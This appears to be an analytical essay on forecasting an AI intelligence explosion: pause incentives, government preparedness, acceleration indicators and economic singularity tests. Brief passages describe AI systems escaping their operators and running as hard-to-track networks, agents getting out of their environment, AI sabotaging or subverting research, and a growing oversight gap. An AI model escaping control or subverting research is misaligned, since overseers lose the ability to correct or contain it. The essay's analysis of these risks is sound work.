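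The longer a company pauses, the further it falls behind its rivals. If rivals double their capabilities every four months, a company that stops for two weeks falls behind by about 8 per cent, while a six-month pause leaves its rivals almost three times as far along. If they double every two months, the same six-month pause leaves them eight times as far along. Faster progress therefore makes a long pause a greater competitive disadvantage when people most need one.

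Anthropic has acknowledged this pressure. Its safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Six months later it paused some of its training anyway. A short pause was therefore possible without the pledge, but the company has said it might not make a long one alone.

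A shared limit would remove much of this disadvantage, because nobody would fall behind. Chan and colleagues propose that governments could create one by requiring safety measures before a company continues, capping how far capabilities may rise within a given period, or preparing to stop particular research jobs in data centres. Governments could also require automated research to take place on networks with no outside connection. To make agreements between countries possible, they could start now to develop ways to verify compliance and channels for sharing news of incidents.

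The cap would be the hardest to write because it needs a unit, and how fast AI seems to progress depends on the unit chosen. A company could also keep its test scores down by not training for the tests. Stopping research jobs in data centres is simpler to define but easier to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favours. Slowing research could also delay cures and other benefits.

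These obstacles make the process hard to manage but not unmanageable, and they are good reasons to fear that governments and companies will leave it unmanaged. To show that it is unmanageable, someone would have to identify a point after which no person could stop it, even with the full support of every government. Chan and colleagues describe a possible case in which AI systems that had escaped their operators keep running on computers elsewhere, as networks that people find hard to track down and shut off. The agents in the July attack did get out of their intended environment, but OpenAI could still contain them. Future systems might be much better at hiding, and if they also had aims of their own, Vinge's reply to Drexler about the slow-witted captors would apply. That danger depends mainly on the systems' abilities and aims, though speed adds to it by leaving people less time to find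 out what those are.

For the same reason, much depends on what people do before any acceleration starts. By the arithmetic above, a government that starts drafting a law once progress is ten times as fast will be far too late, while one that has already passed the law, chosen the agency and practised the response in war games needs only to decide when to act. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare such measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They admit that nobody has yet precisely defined an intelligence explosion, so even officials with a plan ready would still have to agree on when to activate it.

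## What should be visible before a singularity

Officials who plan to act once the evidence is strong enough need to know what to look for. The singularity claim can help them only if some observations would count against it. The prediction that AI will keep improving rules out very little, since it would hold even if AI improved at a constant pace for decades. A testable prediction specifies how the pace of progress will change and by what date.

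Cunningham and colleagues consider a feedback loop whose outside inputs, such as staff and chips, stay fixed. Progress accelerates if a 1 per cent gain in software raises the speed of further progress by more than 1 per cent, stays steady if the rise is exactly 1 per cent, and fizzles out if the rise is smaller. But AI companies add staff and chips every year, which can hide a weak loop, as rising research spending long did in the chip industry.

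If acceleration is coming, it should appear first inside AI companies, which can use a new model the day they finish it. It should appear next in fields where results are harder to check, and finally in economic statistics. Because the earliest signs would come from inside AI companies, they would be the weakest evidence about whether ordinary life will change, even though they would give the most warning.

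### Inside AI research

The clearest sign would be progress that speeds up while a company's staff and computing power stay constant. Companies are unlikely to stop hiring and buying chips to test this, but researchers could estimate the effect from company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by what the company spends on each. Suppose a company spends a third of its budget on staff and two-thirds on chips. If the number of staff doubles and the number of chips triples, research effort grows about 2.6-fold. If software efficiency usually grows as fast as research effort but this time grew fivefold, better AI would be one likely cause. If the singularity claim is right, that gap should widen every year.

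The companies have not published the figures for this calculation. Total spending is not enough, because chips get cheaper while wages do not, and no standard price index covers that mix. An easier method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Answers of 10, 10 and 100 per cent would mean that neither input helps much without the other, so extra AI researchers would soon run short of chips. These would only be opinions, but asking every six months would show whether the shortage was getting worse.

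A second sign is a shorter generation time, which is the time between one leading model and the successor it helps to build. The dates when training starts and ends would be a better measure of this than release dates, because a company may hold back a finished model for safety reasons or give a minor update a new number.

The third sign is that each gain in capability raises research productivity by more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop sustains itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research about 15 per cent more productive, and that the recent figure is roughly 9 per cent. The trial suggested earlier, in which only some teams get a new model, would measure this productivity gain directly.

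A sustained doubling of the pace of progress would not be enough to show that the feedback loop is getting stronger, because it could be a one-off step to a faster steady pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic is already close to one doubling. A second doubling, without faster growth in staff and chips, would be much better evidence.

### Fourteen measures of automated research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen measures that would show how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still supervise it:

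- Five come from experiments: how well AI does research tasks; how people, AI and mixed teams compare on them; how often a company's safeguards catch an AI system told to sabotage research; how models misbehave in tests; and how much less computing power a fixed score requires each year.
- Two come from surveys: how much staff think AI speeds up their work, and what part AI plays in major decisions, such as which models to train or release.
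- Three come from daily work: how researchers spend their time; what share of AI-made code and analysis has defects, at each level of human review; and how often AI systems try to subvert real research.
- Four come from company records: the number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how computing power divides among activities; computing's share of research spending; and a list of what AI may do without human approval.

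The computing power needed to reach a fixed score is the most direct measure of progress. Computing's share of spending is easy to misread, because it should rise if AI replaces researchers but also rises when a company buys chips to train larger models. A shrinking research staff would be a more striking sign of replacement. But staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to figures from Cunningham and colleagues, so AI was not yet reducing the need for people.

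About half of the measures concern what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between the supervision that research needs and the supervision it gets. If AI took part in more major decisions while reviewers missed more of its errors, people would be losing control even if progress did not speed up. These measures therefore test whether change is moving beyond control, which growth rates cannot show.

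Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish similar figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that none of these figures measures how well staff understand the work, and that neither company has said what value would trigger limits. Without such a value, people can argue about whether each new figure is high enough to matter.

### Beyond code and mathematics

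As the growth models showed, progress could accelerate on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, without spreading to the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues call this an acceleration in narrow capabilities.

For example, one doubling of software efficiency might raise broad ability by 10 points, the next by 5 and the one after by 2.5. If the gains kept halving, broad ability would never rise by more than 20 points in total, however fast the doublings came. If every doubling added 10 points instead, broad ability would accelerate along with the software. Cunningham and colleagues think the gains could shrink if the broad skills depend on data that is hard to get.

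The second group of signs therefore comes from work that is slow or expensive to check, such as choosing a research question or planning a laboratory experiment. If acceleration is spreading, AI should improve at these tasks at a rising pace, even if it starts well behind. The latest result mentioned earlier counts against that view, since the original authors rejected both open-ended research projects that AI agents attempted in July 2026, but two projects are too few to establish a trend. A good test would repeat the exercise every six months with new questions and with judges who don't know whether a person or an AI system did the work.

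### Nordhaus's two routes to a singularity

Nordhaus (2021) presented the most complete set of economic tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* and concluded that a singularity was not near. He considered two ways rapid progress in information technology could speed up the whole economy.

One possible route to faster growth is through demand. In an economy that produces only information and handicrafts, productivity might grow by 10 per cent a year in information and not at all in handicrafts. If people spend half their money on each, their consumption grows by about 5 per cent a year. As information gets cheaper, they might buy so much more of it that it takes 90 per cent of their spending, and growth rises to about 9 per cent. Or they might spend most of the savings on handicrafts, and growth falls towards zero. Growth cannot exceed 10 per cent in either case, so demand alone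 cannot produce a singularity.

The other route works through supply, and Nordhaus (2017) sets it out in a working paper version. Companies produce with labour, which grows slowly, and information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. Output growth is then:

Growth of output = α × (growth in the quantity and quality of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is the percentage by which output rises with a 1 per cent increase in capital. In a competitive economy it equals capital's share of national income. How α changes depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If the elasticity is below 1, labour remains the bottleneck, capital's share shrinks, and growth in output per person tends to zero. If it is exactly 1, capital's share and the growth rate settle at constant values. If it is above 1, capital's share approaches 100 per cent.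 The economy then consists of information capital producing more information capital, which improves every year, and the growth rate rises without limit.

Nordhaus simulated this last case with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10 per cent a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages are rising by 200 per cent a year in year 80, although capital's owners receive nearly all the income. Nordhaus dates the singularity to the moment when annual growth passes 20 per cent, which happens in his simulation when capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent. This is not a mathematical singularity, because output is still finite on every date.

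### How the tests came out

Nordhaus tested the demand route with 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012, and the result was negative. The goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of spending, which lowered overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information goods took a growing share, but their individual categories showed no consistent pattern.

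He then ran six tests of the supply route, with these results in the 2017 version:

| Test | What the American data showed | Result | Time until growth passes 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 100 years |
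| Capital growing faster and faster relative to output | Ratio fell slowly after 1960, then levelled off | Negative | – |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Hidden gains from information technology showing up in other industries | No broad rise in productivity there up to 2014 | Negative | – |

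Both dates come from extending past trends. At 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would reach 80 per cent in 2100, give or take 20 years. The table in Nordhaus rounds this to a century. Nordhaus warns that housing and measurement problems may account for much of the rise.

The tests are useful, but the dates deserve little weight because they are based on the assumption that the economy will keep changing at its past pace, which proponents of a singularity deny. All the data also predate ChatGPT. Extending a past trend cannot predict some changes, as one of Nordhaus's own examples shows. When an airline cuts the number of pilots in a cockpit from two to one, output per pilot doubles, but when it cuts the last pilot, output per pilot becomes infinite.

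### The tests in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* reruns three of Nordhaus's tests every month: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and information capital's share of all capital. It drops the elasticity and the hidden gains because nobody publishes timely figures for them. It also drops the ratio of capital to output. In an economy that machines run, this ratio might rise, or it might eventually fall because each machine produces so much, so neither change would count against the claim.

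The Stanford economists added several measures, including real interest rates and energy use. The most original is the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. For electronics, a share of 100 per cent would mean that machines were making machines without human labour.

On 1 July 2026, the twelve indicators stood as follows:

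| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of total productivity and of output per hour; energy use; capital's share through the supply chain, both for electronics and for the highest industry |
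| Contradictory evidence | None |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation". It rates each indicator by comparing recent values with a range simulated from the indicator's behaviour up to 2019. A value above 80 per cent of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95 per cent as strong. Six of the twelve indicators passed the 80 per cent mark, whereas two or three should pass it by chance if nothing had changed.

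That is less impressive than it sounds, because several indicators measure nearly the same thing and so tend to rise together. The simulations also start from each indicator's 2010 level and assume no trend after that, so an older upward trend that continues can count as strong evidence. Both of the strong indicators are continuing such trends. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's June edition, interest rates were still rated neutral, and the description beside them stayed the same when the rating changed.

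Rising investment could also lift most of the indicators, even if AI never produces the expected gains. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about double that. New data centres add to output, electricity use and the stock of information equipment as soon as companies build them. Wachter and Wachter calculate that this spending makes sense if a boom raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. But they chose that figure to match the investment, so it is not evidence that the boom will happen.

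Productivity is harder to raise by spending alone, and it has not departed from recent levels. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

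Paul Christiano proposed a simpler economic sign in 2018 to define a slow "takeoff". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. As AI Impacts quotes him, it is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

Even "slow" growth in this sense is much faster than today's. At 3 per cent a year, roughly the current rate, world output takes between 23 and 24 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year. Christiano treats this as an early warning, but it is almost exactly the rate at which Nordhaus would declare a singularity. Christiano expects the warning because he thinks very powerful AI will arrive some years before incredibly powerful AI and will speed up growth in the meantime.

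The warning might be short. If the growth rate started at 3 per cent and doubled every two years, the first four-year doubling would end after nearly seven years, and the first one-year doubling would begin about twenty months later. If the growth rate doubled much more than once a year, the first four-year doubling would not end before the first one-year doubling began.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that gradual progress in AI could fail the test too, because AI might be a tiny part of the economy until shortly before it dominates. A commenter on the same post worked out when this would happen if AI could do everything people do. If AI's output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people. AI's output grew from almost nothing to that level over the previous four years, so total output has already doubled and the takeoff counts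 as slow.

If AI's output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people. By then, AI has added about 12 per cent to world output in four years, far short of a doubling. A year earlier, it accounted for about 1 per cent of the economy. AI's growth rate is constant in this example, so a sudden jump in world output need not mean that AI progress accelerated.

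Output can also understate change. If AI makes half of a fixed basket of goods ten times cheaper, the basket costs 55 per cent of what it did before. If it makes those goods ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs 50 per cent. More seriously, people could lose control of AI before growth rises at all, which is why *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* rejects Christiano's definition. Normal growth figures are therefore evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but not that it is safe.

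### The signs side by side

The table lists the signs in the order they should appear. "Fizzling" describes a feedback loop that no longer makes up for harder problems.

| Sign | Accelerating | Steady | Fizzling | Latest reading | What could confuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress, after allowing for staff and chips | Keeps rising | Constant | Falls | Not published; Anthropic's overall pace about twice its old one (October 2026) | Rising investment; a one-off improvement |
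| Generation time | Keeps shrinking | Constant | Lengthens | No regular figures | Delayed releases; minor updates |
| Research gain from one more ECI point | Above about 15% | About 15% | Below about 15% | About 9%, very roughly (September 2026) | Staff overestimating their own gains |
| Best ECI score | More points each year | Same number each year | Fewer points each year | 14 points a year since September 2024 (September 2026) | Rising investment; unreleased models |
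| Work that is hard to check | Improves at a rising pace | Improves at a constant pace | Stalls while test scores rise | Experts rejected two out of two projects (July 2026) | Unrecorded human help; few trials |
| US productivity growth | Rises year after year | Stays near its usual rate | Stays near its usual rate or falls | No break from recent levels (July 2026) | Booms and recessions; slow adoption |
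| Capital's share of US income | Rises ever faster towards 100% | Rises slowly or levels off | Levels off | Still on its old upward trend (July 2026) | Housing; measurement problems |
| World output | Doubles in eight years, then four, then two | Doubles in 20 to 25 years | Doubles more slowly | Took 19 years to double (2000 to 2019) | Poorer countries catching up; data-centre construction |

The third row covers the case where staff and chips stop growing. With a gain of 9 per cent a point, AI progress can stay steady or even speed up as long as companies keep adding enough of both.

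### What early data cannot settle

Even perfect measurements of progress so far could neither confirm nor rule out a mathematical singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord adds up the time that each further gain in capability takes, all the way to infinity. If the total is finite, there is a singularity. Whether it is finite depends on how long the gains take at levels of capability that nobody has reached.

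Two of Ord's equations show that growth leading to a singularity can look much like growth that doesn't in early data. In the first, the growth rate rises in proportion to a power of capability, which leads to a singularity. In the second, it rises in proportion to the logarithm of capability, which gives very fast growth that never becomes infinite. Both can describe a system whose doubling time falls from a year to six months as its capability rises from 10 to 100, with growth rates that differ by at most about 6 per cent over that range. About two years and five months after capability reaches 100, it becomes infinite under the first equation and reaches about 13,000 under the second.

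Ord's equations for growth without a singularity cover a narrow range, and he admits that duplicated effort or harder problems could easily push growth out of that range. But the time needed to train each model makes growth without a singularity more likely. Monthly gains of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, for example, fit a curve that never reaches infinity, as we saw with the growth models. The difference hardly matters for anyone deciding what to do, because a 130-fold rise in under two and a half years would be an emergency either way.

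Acceleration is easier to detect than a singularity, but mild acceleration takes years to show. The best ECI score was 167 in September 2026. The table compares a steady pace of 15 points a year with a pace that starts at 15 and rises by a fifth every year, and with one that doubles every year.

| | September 2027 | September 2028 | September 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pace | 182 | 197 | 212 |
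| Pace rises by a fifth each year | 183 | 203 | 227 |
| Pace doubles each year | 189 | 232 | 318 |

After two years, mild acceleration has added only about six points, equal to five months of ordinary progress. A single early or late release could create or hide a gap of that size. After three years, the gap is 15 points, which is much harder to attribute to release timing. If the pace doubles every year, the difference is obvious by the second year, though by then there may be little time left to respond. Measuring scores far above today's would also require harder tests than those now in the index.

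### What should change someone's mind

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion within a few years should give up that forecast if the best ECI score is still near 197 in September 2028 and companies are not holding back much better models. That score would be consistent with a slower acceleration, but a score near 212 a year later would not be. Jack Clark thinks an AI system will likely train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. If that happens and progress continues at the old pace for another year, it would be the strongest evidence against an intelligence explosion, because full automation would have failed to produce the acceleration it was supposed to cause.

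A sceptic should accept that the loop sustains itself, at least for now, if controlled comparisons of two successive models both show a research gain above the threshold, currently about 15 per cent a point, and if the pace of progress keeps rising while staff and chips grow no faster than before. Companies could produce this evidence by the end of 2027 if they started measuring soon. A sceptic who expects the acceleration to stay narrow should name some hard-to-check tasks now and agree to reconsider if AI does them as well as experts by the end of 2028.

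Neither side should wait for world output to settle the question, because a four-year doubling that began in January 2027 would not be complete until the end of 2030. But continued slow growth would eventually count against believers. If the growth rate doubled every two years, it would have to reach about 6 per cent in 2030 and 12 per cent in 2032 for world output to double in the four years ending in 2035. If growth were still near 3 per cent in 2032, a slow takeoff by 2035 would be very unlikely, and anyone who still expected a transformed economy by then would have to predict a sudden change.
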